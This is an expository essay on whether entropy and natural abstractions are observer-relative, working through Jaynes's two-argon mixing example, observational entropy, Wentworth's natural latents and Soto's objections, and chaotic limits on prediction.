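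We can also find the difference by counting. Suppose there are 1,000 molecules of each kind. All the A1 molecules start on the left, and after mixing, each half has 500 of each kind. The entropy is the logarithm of the number of molecular arrangements consistent with what an experimenter records.

| What the experimenter records | Entropy before mixing | Entropy after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| How many molecules are on the left | 1,994 bits | 1,994 bits |
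| How many of each kind are on the left | 0 bits | 1,989 bits |

After mixing, the two experimenters almost agree. Before mixing, only one arrangement fits the first experimenter's description, while the second's would fit the mixed gas equally well. The change in the bottom row is almost exactly one bit per molecule. One bit per atom in two moles of argon is 11.5 joules per kelvin.

### Why both experimenters are right

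Today's experimenter predicts that mixing argon will yield no work, which is correct for every experiment that doesn't use whifnium or whafnium. The later experimenter predicts 3.46 kilojoules of work with the special pistons and gets it. Jaynes adds that the later experimenter could put those pistons away, treat argon as one gas again, and still predict every result correctly. The entropy depends on which variables are in use, and anyone using the same variables should get the same value.

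The amount of work obtained from mixing the gases doesn't depend on what the experimenter believes. Someone who has only ordinary pistons will get no work from the mixing, even if they are convinced that there are two kinds of argon. With whifnium and whafnium pistons, a sceptic who switches on the machine will get 3.46 kilojoules while still denying that there are two kinds.

Using too few variables can lead to visible errors. Suppose today's experimenter doesn't know what the special pistons are made of and watches someone else operate them. The surroundings lose 3.46 kilojoules of heat, all of it becomes work, and the argon looks exactly as it did at the start. The entropy of the surroundings has fallen by 11.5 joules per kelvin with no apparent increase elsewhere, which looks like a violation of the second law. An experimenter who knows about the two kinds of argon sees no violation,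 because the entropy of the argon has risen by the same amount.

A third person who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could play the same trick on this experimenter. Jaynes therefore advises anyone who sees an apparent violation of the second law to look for a variable they have missed. He treated failures of maxent the same way, as with Wolf's dice.

Jaynes compares the available work to the number of fish a person can catch, which is an objective fact although it depends on what the person knows about fish. The comparison holds only if the knowledge is true and the person can act on it. Jaynes tends to treat knowledge and control as one thing, because in his story the new elements bring both. But as with Rovelli's filtered pistons, someone who has read about whifnium but doesn't own any can't extract the work.

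The statistical claim is that entropy depends on an observer's information, and the thermodynamic claim is that it depends on which variables the observer can measure and control. Neither claim is about personal belief. Entropy also depends on the observer having some limit, since it would be zero for someone who controlled every atom. Its value changes with what that limit is, unlike the grey of a newspaper photograph.

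### A term that experiments may leave open

Jaynes finds the same kind of freedom in the ordinary formula for the entropy of a gas. If an experimenter heats and expands a simple gas of N molecules and applies Clausius's definition, the result is

S = k [N ln V + (3/2) N ln T] + k f(N).

Because N never varied in these experiments, f(N) can be any function of N. If f(N) is zero, the formula implies that the entropy rises by 2R ln 2 when we remove a partition between two moles of the same argon. If f(N) is −N ln N, the rise is exactly zero.

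Textbooks usually choose the second option and say that only quantum theory, in which particles of the same kind are truly identical, can justify it. Jaynes disagrees. Following the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, he derives the term −N ln N from the requirement that doubling the amount of gas at the same temperature and density should double its entropy. He says that neither classical nor quantum theory imposes this requirement by itself, and that it fails for some systems with long-range forces such as gravity.

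A larger set of experiments can determine the term f(N), which was arbitrary in the smaller set. For example, when molecules can move between a liquid and its vapour, the way entropy varies with N affects the vapour pressure, which we can measure.

### Does experiment fix the entropy after all?

*Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) uses measurements of this kind to argue against the anthropomorphic view. A heat measurement gives only differences in entropy, but the third law of thermodynamics gives all materials a common zero of entropy at absolute zero. The paper argues that this zero is not a convention, because giving two phases of a material different zeros would predict the wrong temperature for the change between them. For example, the melting point of ice equals the heat it absorbs as it melts divided by the rise in its entropy.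 For one mole, that is 6,010 joules divided by 22 joules per kelvin, or 273 K. Adding one joule per kelvin to the entropy of the liquid would lower the predicted melting point to about 261 K.

The objection shows that two people can't assign whatever entropies they like to states that an experiment connects, but it doesn't settle the argon case. A1 and A2 absorb heat identically, so cooling a box of separated argon and a box of mixed argon towards absolute zero would give the same heat measurements. The disorder of the mixture would remain in the frozen solid, and only a process that affects the two kinds differently could reveal it.

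Neumaier, who earlier objected to Jaynes's choice of constraints, says in *Entropy and knowledge* that two models of a system will have the same entropy if both are adequate to the situation. Today's experimenter has an adequate model if the situation includes only experiments that are possible today, but not if it also includes experiments with whifnium. Jaynes could accept Neumaier's statement if only today's experiments count. If later ones count too, nobody can be sure of having an adequate model, because another kind of argon may always turn up.

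### The case that thermodynamics is objective

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, accept that entropy is relative to what an agent can do, but deny that this makes it subjective. They call thermodynamics "resource-relative". In several modern versions of the theory, one starts with a list of available operations and works out which changes of state they can bring about. The list describes physical means, not beliefs, and the agent who performs the operations need not be human. In Robertson and Prunkl's version of the argon story, Alice can tell the two gases apart and Bob can't, so only Alice loses an opportunity to do work when the gases mix.

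Their main opponent on this point is the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a quantity is more objective the less it varies between perspectives. In special relativity, the time between two events depends on the observer's motion, so on a strict reading of Nozick it is less objective than the combination of time and distance that all observers agree on. Robertson and Prunkl reply that, as with the speed of the train, everyone agrees on the time once the frame is specified, and they call such a quantity less fundamental but not less objective.

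This seems right about the argon. Alice and Bob can agree that the mixing entropy is 11.5 joules per kelvin relative to Alice's equipment and zero relative to Bob's. The comparison with relativity is imperfect, though. A moving observer can calculate the time in another frame from their own measurements and the relative speed. Alice can work out Bob's description by ignoring the difference between the gases, but Bob can't work out hers, because his readings contain no information about how much A1 is in each half.

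Robertson and Prunkl also answer James Clerk Maxwell's older argument that heat and work differ only in that heat is motion we find confused and work is motion we can direct. They reply that quantum mechanics lets us define both without mentioning order or minds. Work is the average energy a system gains when someone changes its external conditions, for example by moving a wall, and heat is the average energy it gains through interaction with its surroundings.

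These averages require probabilities. Robertson and Prunkl rely on quantum probabilities, which they say most people consider the most objective in nature, although they grant that the interpretation of quantum mechanics affects what these probabilities are. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, think that more objective probabilities would not remove the appearance of subjectivity, because it comes from the relational character of thermodynamics. They start instead from passivity. A state is passive if no cycle of external changes can extract work from it, so passivity already refers to what an outside agent can do.

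Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who handles molecules one at a time, poses another difficulty. If a demon could sort the mixed argons without doing work, we could run the pistons repeatedly, and the second law would hold only for agents who lack the demon's skill. The usual answer is Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of a record produces at least k ln 2 of entropy. To sort the argon, the demon has to record at least one bit for each of 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms. At 300 K, erasing those records takes at least 3.46 kilojoules, which is exactly what the pistons yield.

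Robertson and Prunkl acknowledge that philosophers of physics fiercely dispute the principle. They add that nobody expects even the most cleverly designed molecular machine to exceed the theoretical maximum efficiency of an engine. That is good evidence that the second law doesn't depend on our clumsiness, but it doesn't explain why.

### Observational entropy

Some recent work in physics writes the choice of measurement into the definition of entropy. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, and Šafránek, Deutsch and Aguirre revived it in *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermodynamics* (2017) under the name observational entropy. If a measurement has possible results x, its observational entropy (leaving out the constant k) is

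S = −Σ pₓ log (pₓ / Vₓ) = −Σ pₓ log pₓ + Σ pₓ log Vₓ.

Here pₓ is the probability of result x, and Vₓ is the number of microstates that give that result. The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of the measurement result. The second is the average Boltzmann entropy that remains once the result is known.

For example, the hidden machine from the background section pushes all four molecules of the toy gas to the left with probability 1/2, and otherwise places two on each side at random. The distribution is the same in every row of this table.

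| What we measure | Uncertainty about the result | Average uncertainty left | Observational entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| The side that molecule 1 is on | 0.81 bits | 3 bits | 3.81 bits |
| The number of molecules on the left | 1 bit | 1.29 bits | 2.29 bits |
| The side that every molecule is on | 2.29 bits | 0 bits | 2.29 bits |

Observational entropy can't be lower than the Gibbs entropy of the distribution, which is 2.29 bits here. *Basics of observational entropy* (2020) states the quantum version of this rule. Counting the molecules on the left is enough to reach this minimum, because the machine makes all arrangements with the same count equally likely.

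This definition also connects Jaynes to Boltzmann. *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) describes observational entropy as the greatest entropy compatible with the results of the measurement, so someone who knew only the probabilities pₓ would get the same value from maxent. If we apply the formula to a single known microstate, one result has probability 1 and the entropy is log Vₓ. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) proves that this is the Boltzmann entropy. It still depends on the measurement, even though the microstate is known. The thermodynamic half of Jaynes's remark can therefore be true without the statistical half.

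A measurement involves a choice of variables and a choice of precision. According to *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020), the physical set-up often determines the right variables, while the volumes Vₓ depend on the instrument's precision. For a large gas, precision hardly matters. Measuring energy ten times more finely lowers the Boltzmann entropy by about k ln 10, or 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Learning to distinguish the two argons changes the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin, and this change is proportional to the number of atoms. Goldstein and colleagues' claim that the human element in Boltzmann entropy matters less in larger systems is therefore right about precision, but not about a variable like the type of argon.

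In *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025) add a prior to the distribution and the measurement. The prior contains what we know before measuring, and they get it from maxent, using constraints such as a known average energy. The volume Vₓ is then the prior probability of result x multiplied by the effective number of microstates that the constraints allow. For example, if we already know that two of the toy gas's four molecules are on the left, six microstates are possible, so the volume for "molecule 1 is on the left" is 3 instead of 8.

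A system can satisfy the constraints of many priors, which makes them all valid, but Schindler and colleagues find that only some of these priors are good, meaning that they lead to an entropy that tends to increase. In an isolated system, a coarse measurement must give about the same results for a good prior as for the system's actual state averaged over a long time. The Boltzmann distribution meets this condition in their examples, which have no extra conserved quantities like those of the rubidium gases. An observer can therefore choose a prior, but whether it is a good one depends on how the system moves.

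### What stays the same when the entropy changes

Jaynes called entropy anthropomorphic, but he never said the same of energy. He counted total mass and total energy as "physically real" properties of the microstate and said that entropy can't be one. In the example of the two argons, the experimenters agree on the gas's energy both before and after the mixing, although they disagree about the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin.

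They also agree about temperature and pressure, even though thermodynamics defines both of these through entropy:

1/T = ∂S/∂E and P/T = ∂S/∂V.

Temperature depends only on the slope of the entropy with respect to energy. For the separated argons, the two experimenters' entropies differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the energy or volume of the gas, so the slopes are equal. An observer-relative entropy can therefore yield the same temperature for both observers.

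Measured energy depends partly on the instrument, although a system's actual energy levels do not. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025), in *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, consider an instrument that can't distinguish closely spaced energy levels and so has to give each group a single value. To be consistent with thermodynamics, that value has to change with temperature and can't simply be the average of the levels. For two levels with energies of 0 and kT, it is 0.38 kT. With a coarser instrument, the work and entropy that an experimenter assigns to a process may also change, and an irreversible process may even look reversible. Yet Rubino and colleagues show that the laws relating these quantities, including the second law, have the same form at every precision.

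Jaynes's remark therefore gives no reason to think that the energy in Wentworth's summary depends on an observer, but it does raise the question of which variables the summary should include. Today's experimenter can predict everything that happens to a box of mixed argon from its energy, its volume and the number of argon atoms. The later experimenter needs separate counts of A1 and A2 atoms, because the total doesn't determine how far a whifnium piston will move. Those counts were facts about the gas long before anyone discovered whifnium, and mixing the gases doesn't change them, but until the discovery they didn't affect any prediction an experimenter could test.

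## Whether abstractions disappear when nothing is unknown

The two argon experimenters describe the same gas differently because one of them can measure more than the other. An observer who knew the exact position and momentum of every molecule would give probability 1 to one microstate and 0 to all the others, so the Gibbs entropy would be zero. The mutual information between any two parts of the gas would also be zero, because someone who already knows both parts can't learn about one from the other.

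This is awkward for Wentworth's theory, which defines a natural latent by two conditions on a probability distribution. If only one microstate is possible, a constant meets both conditions, and so does every function of the microstate, because each has only one possible value. Energy therefore qualifies, but so do the number of molecules in the left half of the box and the position of molecule 17 at noon. Any two natural latents still contain the same information, but only because none of them contains any. If energy stops being special once someone knows enough, its special status seems to have come from people's ignorance and not from the gas.

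The Telephone Theorem has the same weakness, because the constraints in Wentworth's original post, *The Telephone Theorem*, only have to hold "with probability 1". Conservation of energy meets this condition. But suppose that exactly half the molecules are on the left at noon and, by coincidence, again at 12:01. For an observer who gives all the probability to this one history, the number on the left is also the same at both times with probability 1.

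### Knowing only the energy

Energy stops being a useful source of information well before the observer knows everything. In Wentworth and Lorell's gas example, the observer is at first uncertain about the temperature, and learns what to expect from other chunks of the gas by measuring one. An observer who already knows the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules also knows its temperature, and learns almost nothing about one chunk from another. A faint connection remains because the total energy is fixed, so if one group of molecules has more than its share, the rest must have less. But the energies of two groups that each contain 1 per cent of a large gas share only about 0.00007 bits of information.

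The same thing happens over time. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems whose state, after some number of steps, splits into a part that almost certainly hasn't changed and a part that has ranged over all its possible values. They expect the unchanging part to be a natural latent between the early state and the late one. In the baker's map, the unchanging part is the point's colour, which is one of eight and stands in for energy. The table shows how many bits of information the first reading gives about a later one.

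| Steps after the first reading | Colour not known beforehand | Colour known beforehand | Whole state known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

After twenty steps, an observer can learn only the colour from the first reading, so an observer who already knew the colour learns nothing from it.

Yet an observer who knows a gas's energy still needs that value to make predictions. Someone who thinks the temperature is 600 K when it is 300 K will expect the molecules to move 41 per cent too fast. Mutual information doesn't capture this usefulness, because it measures how much an observer learns on average by finding something out. To show that a known energy matters, we have to ask what the observer would have predicted if the energy had been different, even though the observer knows it isn't.

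### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and both are equally likely. Under either bias, the probability that two flips match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each flip taken alone is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the mutual information between two flips is

1 + 0.82 log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.32 bits.

A person who sees one head suspects that the coin favours heads and expects another. But someone who knows that the bias is 0.9 gives heads the same probability whatever the first flip was.

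| What the person knows | Entropy of one flip | Information one flip gives about the bias | Mutual information between two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias is 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |
| The bias is 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The result of every flip | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With two batches of 100 flips instead of two single flips, the bias is almost an exact natural latent for the person in the top row. Each batch reveals the bias almost with certainty, and the batches share almost exactly 1 bit of information. For the people in the other two rows, a constant is enough.

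The coin is the same in every row. If its bias is 0.9, each batch will have about 90 heads, whatever an observer knows. The similarity between the batches therefore comes from the coin, but the mutual information between them also depends on what the observer knows. This suggests looking for a definition of a natural summary that captures the similarity without referring to anyone's information.

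### Conservation without probabilities

The energy of the isolated gas stays constant along every possible history, regardless of what anyone knows or what probabilities they assign. The number of molecules on the left stayed constant only by coincidence, since from most other starting points it would have changed. Conservation of energy remains informative even to someone who knows the actual microstate, because it covers all the microstates that the gas could have had.

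But conservation doesn't show that everything else is lost, so Wentworth's conclusion still needs a separate claim about loss.

We can state one such claim using only what is possible and what is impossible. After twenty steps of the baker's map, the states that fit one initial reading have spread out so far that the instrument could show any reading of the same colour, but none of a different colour. This fact about the map would be true even if somebody knew the point's exact position.

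However, this claim still depends on an instrument that reads ten digits. With unlimited digits, only one state would fit the first reading, and no information would be lost. Possibility is also too crude to define most summaries. Any sequence of 100 flips can occur with either bias, so the first batch of flips rules out nothing about the second, and the coin's bias would not count as a summary under this definition. The same problem arises for a gas that mixes thoroughly, because a few of the microstates that fit an ordinary reading will eventually send every molecule into the left half of the box. We ignore these microstates because they are such a small share of the total, but defining that share requires a measure over the microstates.

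### An observer inside the world

Another reply is that nobody could have complete knowledge, so it doesn't matter what would happen to the theory if somebody did. Wentworth gave this reply in the AXRP interview when Daniel Filan pressed him about deterministic worlds. His first answer, described earlier, was that many states of a billiard table look the same to one person.

Filan then objected that he is a physical system too. In a chaotic system, a ball's final position depends on tiny details of its initial position. In that sense, he said, the balls do "an amazing job of measuring" their own initial state, and he asked why he wasn't doing equally well.

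Wentworth conceded that a person could happen to start out with a perfect record of the balls, and that such a world would be coherent. In practice, though, people don't start out with one. So at this point in the conversation, ignorance is something we observe about people, and determinism neither requires it nor rules it out.

Wentworth added that chaos makes each thing a very good measure of only a few particular things. The first ten binary digits of a changing number may come to depend on a hundred digits of its starting value, but they can still hold at most ten bits of information. One of the ten might show whether the number of 1s among those hundred digits is odd or even, which, as with the row of coins described earlier, gives no clue to any single digit. So a brain can be extremely sensitive to the billiard balls without containing a usable record of them.

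Filan asked again why anyone in a deterministic world would have to reason with probabilities. Wentworth replied that you can't know all the initial conditions "because you're embedded in the system". He guessed that Filan was made of tens of moles of atoms (corrected to thousands in the transcript), where a mole is 6 × 10²³. The rest of the universe has vastly more, so unless it has some extremely simple structure, Filan's atoms can't encode both their own states and the states of everything else.

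A memory of m bits has 2ᵐ possible states. If the world outside has 2ⁿ possible states and n is greater than m, at least two of the world's states must leave the memory in the same state. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, as long as its memory is smaller than the world it records.

The argument is about recording the universe, but Wentworth's example is a box of gas. A human body contains more than 100,000 times as many atoms as a litre of air has molecules, so counting atoms doesn't prove that nobody could record the litre. The argument applies to the box only because no box is perfectly closed, so an observer who wants to keep predicting the gas must also know about the walls, then the room, and then whatever affects the room. The argument also depends on an atom storing only a limited amount of information. In classical physics, one atom's position has infinitely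 many digits, which could in principle encode the positions of all the others. Quantum mechanics rules this out, because a finite region with limited energy has only finitely many distinguishable states.

Quantum mechanics also limits how well anyone can know a single ball. *The Telephone Theorem* relies on this limit when it says chaos quickly amplifies quantum uncertainty in a gas. Heninger applies the limit to pinball in AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. Nobody can locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, and with that precision its position is predictable to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces. Locating it more precisely would make its velocity less certain, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and the prediction would fail after a similar number of bounces.

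Quantum mechanics undermines part of the original objection, because someone can know the complete quantum state of a system while its parts still have entropy. For example, two electrons can be in a joint state that has zero entropy while the spin of each one has an entropy of one bit. Complete knowledge therefore reduces every entropy and all mutual information to zero only in classical physics. This still doesn't restore energy to its special role, because if the known quantum state has a definite energy, measuring one chunk of the gas can't reveal anything new about that energy.

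### A simple beginning

Filan's last objection concerned Wentworth's exception for a world with a very simple structure. He asked whether thermodynamics implies that the universe began in a state of low entropy, which would be easy to encode. An observer with a modest memory might then record that initial state and deduce the rest. Wentworth answered "Not that I know of", and they moved on.

Many physicists do think the universe began with very low entropy, so the objection needs a better answer. One is that even this low entropy was large in absolute terms. Specifying the microstate of a litre of air in a box takes roughly 35 bits per molecule. Learning that all the air started in the left half of the box lowers this by one bit per molecule, to about 34. Common estimates put the entropy of the early universe at around 10⁸⁸ k, far below its present value, but specifying its exact microstate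 would still take about 10⁸⁸ bits, compared with about 10²⁸ atoms in a human body.

The universe might have begun in a state that was simple in a stronger sense, with an exact microstate that had a short description, just as a short program generates all the digits of π even though they look random. An observer could then write down the initial state and would lack only the computing power to work out what follows from it. The theory's mathematics does not easily represent this kind of ignorance, because the rules of probability give probability 1 to everything that follows from what a person knows. An ideal reasoner who knew the initial state and the laws would again have zero entropy. To represent this ignorance, Wentworth's probabilities would have to describe the limits of an observer's calculations as well as their measurements.

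### Which ignorance?

Even if every real observer must be ignorant of something, this doesn't tell us what they are ignorant of. The toy gas has four molecules and sixteen arrangements, so an observer with a three-bit memory can't record the exact arrangement. One observer might record which side each of molecules 1, 2 and 3 is on. Another might record whether molecules 1 and 2 are on the same side, whether 2 and 3 are, and whether 3 and 4 are.

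If all four molecules are on the left, each observer still considers two arrangements possible. The first knows every molecule's side except molecule 4's. The second knows that all four are together but not on which side. If the two arrangements are equally likely, each observer has one bit of uncertainty, but the mutual information between the sides of molecules 1 and 2 is zero for the first observer and one bit for the second. The side that the molecules share is a natural latent for the second observer. It is not a well-defined variable for the first, because molecule 4 may be on the other side.

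Counting doesn't determine the weights either, because the size of the memory gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. If the second observer thinks "all on the left" is 99 times as probable as "all on the right", the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

Wentworth's argument requires ignorance specifically of the fine details. Measuring with rulers and eyes leaves roughly this kind of ignorance because of how instruments interact with matter, but it doesn't follow from the observer being part of the world.

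### Gases that might have been

A different reply is to keep the probabilities but treat them as ranging over the initial states the gas could have had, rather than as describing what an observer doesn't know. Knowing the actual state then doesn't change them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, energy might be the natural summary of a gas because of how the gas would behave from many different starting points, even if someone knows its actual starting point.

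Suppose the biased coin came from a drawer in which half the coins have a bias of 0.9 and half have a bias of 0.1. Someone who knows the bias of the coin in their hand can still calculate that two flips share 0.32 bits of information, but this figure describes the drawer rather than that coin. If people repeatedly draw a coin from the drawer and flip it twice, the two flips will match in 82 per cent of cases.

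The amount of information two flips share depends on the mix of coins in the drawer. If 99 per cent of the coins have a bias of 0.9, two flips share only 0.003 bits, and if all of them do, the flips share none. But as long as the drawer contains both kinds of coin, the flips are independent once the bias is known. Changing the proportions changes how much information the summary carries, but the summary is still the bias.

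For a gas, it is less clear which series of boxes to consider, because the same box could belong to more than one. If a laboratory fills boxes at many different temperatures, one chunk of gas gives information about another chunk in the same box, and temperature is a natural latent. If the laboratory instead keeps every box at exactly 300 K, temperature is a constant across the series.

The laws of mechanics don't settle the matter. Phase-space volume provides a way to compare groups of microstates with the same energy, although it isn't the only measure that the motion preserves. It doesn't determine how probable the different energies are. Classical molecules have no maximum speed, so the total volume over all energies is infinite and can't be turned into probabilities that add up to one. Maxent can provide such probabilities if someone supplies an average energy, but the result is a Boltzmann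 distribution with one definite temperature, under which separate chunks of a dilute gas are already independent. The range of temperatures that makes temperature a natural latent has to come from somewhere else, such as an actual series of gases or, as in Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone's prior uncertainty.

The fine details require much less. In the baker's map, suppose one person spreads probability evenly over x, while another weights each value of x in proportion to x. The second person gives the first digit of x a 75 per cent probability of being 1, the second digit 62.5 per cent, and the eleventh 50.02 per cent. After twenty steps, the instrument shows only digits that started in the eleventh place of x or later, so the two people will make almost identical predictions. Any other smooth set of weights would eventually lead to the same predictions, although weights that vary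 over very short distances would take longer.

By contrast, the observer who gave every unmeasured digit a 90 per cent chance of being 1 never comes to agree with them. At almost all points in the square, 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, so this observer puts all the probability on a set of points with zero total area. The observer who knows the exact state does too, since a single point has no area.

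The counterfactual reading therefore requires a reason to give no weight to sets of zero volume, but not one particular distribution over the fine details. The laws of motion don't supply that reason, because they allow the gas to start from any microstate, including the one it actually started from.

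## Whether observers with different instruments find the same summary

Two observers can agree on all of this and still have different instruments. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether natural summaries depend on what an observer wants and can sense. Starting with wants, he suggested that pressure may seem a useful summary to people because they are large objects that pressure can harm. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

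Wentworth disagreed. If this person measures the gas now to predict where the molecule will be much later, collisions will by then have made nearly everything in the measurement useless. Pressure, temperature and volume therefore still contain all the useful information in it. He allowed an exception for a person who wants to know only a digit many decimal places into the molecule's later position. That person can't predict the digit at all, and so needs no summary.

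Soto replied that pressure doesn't help predict the position either, since a molecule in a sealed box is equally likely to be anywhere at high or low pressure. Both points are correct, because a summary can contain all the useful information available even when there is hardly any. You need only the size and shape of the box to predict where the molecule will be, but you also need the temperature to predict its speed. Depending on what people want to predict, the summary may therefore need fewer numbers, but it never needs more, because nothing else in the reading would improve a prediction.

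Wentworth said that people don't get to pick what to track, because their observations determine which states they can tell apart and they can only choose to ignore some of those distinctions. Soto pointed out that observations depend on sense organs, so an observer with different ones would start from different distinctions and might end up with a different summary. Wentworth agreed. A later post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, discusses many of the same issues, although its writer had nearly finished it before learning of the conversation.

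How much Wentworth conceded depends on how the instruments differ. In the baker's map, each point has one of eight permanent colours and two strings of digits that move one place at every step. The table compares four instruments, assuming all digits and colours are equally probable.

| What the instrument reads | Steps until the digits in the first reading stop helping | What the first reading still predicts |
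|---|---|---|
| Colour, and 10 digits each of x and y | 20 | Colour (3 bits) |
| Colour, and 20 digits each of x and y | 40 | Colour (3 bits) |
| 10 digits each of x and y, but no colour | 20 | Nothing |
| Colour, 10 digits each, and a second permanent label with four values | 20 | Colour and the second label (5 bits) |

The result would also be the same for an instrument that read only digits far down the two strings, because any fixed, finite set of places eventually contains none of its original digits. So the number of digits an observer can read affects how long it takes to reach the final summary. The summary itself depends on which permanent labels the observer can see, and this is how the two experimenters with argon differ.

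### Building new instruments

Wentworth replied that generally intelligent agents can learn new summaries whenever they need them. He compared such an agent's situation to a game in which the players don't learn how to win until late. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources, information and general-purpose tools, which will probably help whatever the goal turns out to be. An agent in that situation has a reason to learn many summaries, even before it knows which ones it will use.

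Soto had raised the question partly because of AI. Wentworth hopes to find recognisable concepts inside an AI system, and Soto wondered whether a system that came to care about some odd arrangement of molecules would develop concepts that people couldn't follow. Wentworth thought people could understand such a concept once they paid attention to it. Soto restated this as the claim that two capable agents will keep extending what they can measure until they can measure nearly the same things. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they can build a thermal camera. He found the claim reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument for it.

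The claim requires that observers have some way to discover which variables they are missing. In the baker's map, a colour-blind observer predicts digits as well as anyone else because colour never affects them, so no failed prediction will ever lead that observer to look for colours. Today's argon experimenter is in the same position until something interacts differently with A1 and A2. Building instruments leads observers to the same summary only if the variables they lack affect something they can already detect.

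### Does the world limit the choice?

The commenter aysja thought Soto had conceded too much to the observer. An observer's concepts differ from the world as a map differs from its territory, but that doesn't mean the territory permits any map at all. Aysja borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the point in America with half the population on either side of it. Anyone can define this point, but it affects very little. Pressure affects many other things, and aysja expected almost any mind trying to model the world to arrive at the concept.

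Soto answered that nobody denies that the world shapes people's concepts. But two very different sets of concepts could both be useful in the same world, and someone has to show that this isn't true of ours. He also thought aysja's test was circular, because we can't say that pressure affects many things until we've decided which things to count.

Simple counting can't single out one division of the toy gas's arrangements. The 16 arrangements can be split into two equal groups in 6,435 ways, one of which is by the side that molecule 1 is on. Relabelling the arrangements can turn any of these divisions into any other. So if all arrangements are equally probable and we count all divisions equally, every division helps to predict the same number of others. The laws of motion do distinguish between the divisions. When a molecule crosses the middle of the box, only that molecule's side changes,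 but after most relabellings the same event would change several variables at once. This supports aysja's view, as long as we count only the effects that physical interactions produce and not every effect that someone could define.

Soto had also considered averaging over observers, so that a natural summary would be one that serves most of them well. This requires choosing how much weight to give each kind of observer. It replaces a probability distribution over molecules with one over observers, which is probably harder to justify.

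Soto develops the circularity argument in *Why does generalization work?* (2024). People can learn from some cases and apply the lesson to others because the quantities they track behave regularly. Soto grants that local and symmetrical laws help to explain this, but he says that the microstates alone give no reason to single out pressure. Pressure matters to someone who already tracks temperature or cares whether a person can survive in the room. We are large-scale patterns, so we notice patterns of a similar kind. A universe that looks random to us might contain other complex patterns that can track each other but that we have no way of picking out.

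One commenter asked for an actual mathematical example of a world in which two such sets of patterns share the same basic stuff, excluding the trivial case of a world made of two separate parts with one set in each. Soto called this the right next question but doubted that anyone could exclude the trivial case cleanly, because the example requires the two sets to be independent. Without such an example, the argument shows that two incompatible sets of concepts are conceivable, but gives no reason to expect them in a gas.

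Another comment on the post argues that an arbitrary category would cost more to measure. Suppose "red" meant a random half of the wavelengths between 400 and 800 nanometres instead of those above 600. With an instrument accurate to within 5 nanometres, you would misjudge ordinary red about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the random half consisted of bands 1 nanometre wide, you would misjudge it about 45 per cent of the time, and doing better would require a more precise instrument, which costs more to run. The commenter anticipates the reply that wavelengths far apart for us might be neighbours for someone else, and asks what reason there is to think so. Physics gives some reason to think otherwise, since nearby wavelengths carry nearly the same energy and most materials respond to them in similar ways.

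A third comment cites a defence by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that good categories correspond to dense clusters of things with similar properties. The commenter notes that this works only if there is an objective probability distribution and an objectively correct way to lay out the space of properties. Jaynes had the same difficulty with his background measure.

### How soon better instruments stop helping

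For observers who differ only in precision, we can calculate how long the differences last. Suppose an observer locates each ball in a gas of billiard balls to within 1 nanometre and wants to predict positions to within 1 centimetre, which is 10⁷ nanometres. If errors double at each collision, the error after n collisions is 2ⁿ nanometres. It reaches 1 centimetre when

n = log₂ 10⁷ = 23.3,

so it passes that size at the 24th collision. For an observer who measures a thousand times more finely, n is log₂ 10¹⁰, or 33.2, and the error passes 1 centimetre at the 34th. The better instrument gives ten more collisions. In general, if errors grow by a factor g at each collision, an initial error δ reaches size L after

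n = log(L/δ) / log g.

Because of the logarithm, even enormous improvements in precision give only a little more time.

Assuming that the error doubles at each collision is cautious. Suppose a ball strikes a disk of radius R at a small distance d to one side of where we expected. The surface there is tilted by about d/R, which turns the rebound by twice that angle. After travelling a distance L, the ball is off by about 2L/R times d. In Heninger's pinball calculation for AI Impacts, R is 2 centimetres and L is 5, so the error grows fivefold at each collision. It goes from 1 nanometre to 1 centimetre in about ten collisions, and measuring a thousand times more finely delays this by only about four collisions.

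*Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) calculates how many collisions it takes for the smallest error that quantum mechanics allows to grow as large as an object's radius. By then, nobody can predict which object will be in the next collision. Each collision multiplies the error by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the object's radius and l is the average distance it travels between collisions. This factor is large in air, where molecules travel far between collisions relative to their size.

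| System | Growth in error per collision | Collisions until the quantum error reaches the object's radius |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 70 times | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 4.6 times | fewer than 1 |
| Air | about 4,250 times | fewer than 1 |

In air, the smallest possible uncertainty about where one molecule will strike another is 2.9 nanometres, about 18 times a molecule's radius. So even a perfect instrument couldn't tell an observer which molecule another will hit next. An air molecule collides about a billion times a second. Even if errors only doubled with each collision, predicting its path for one second would take about 300 million more decimal digits in the first measurement. Differences in precision between a person, an alien and a superintelligence therefore hardly matter for predicting the path of a molecule in air.

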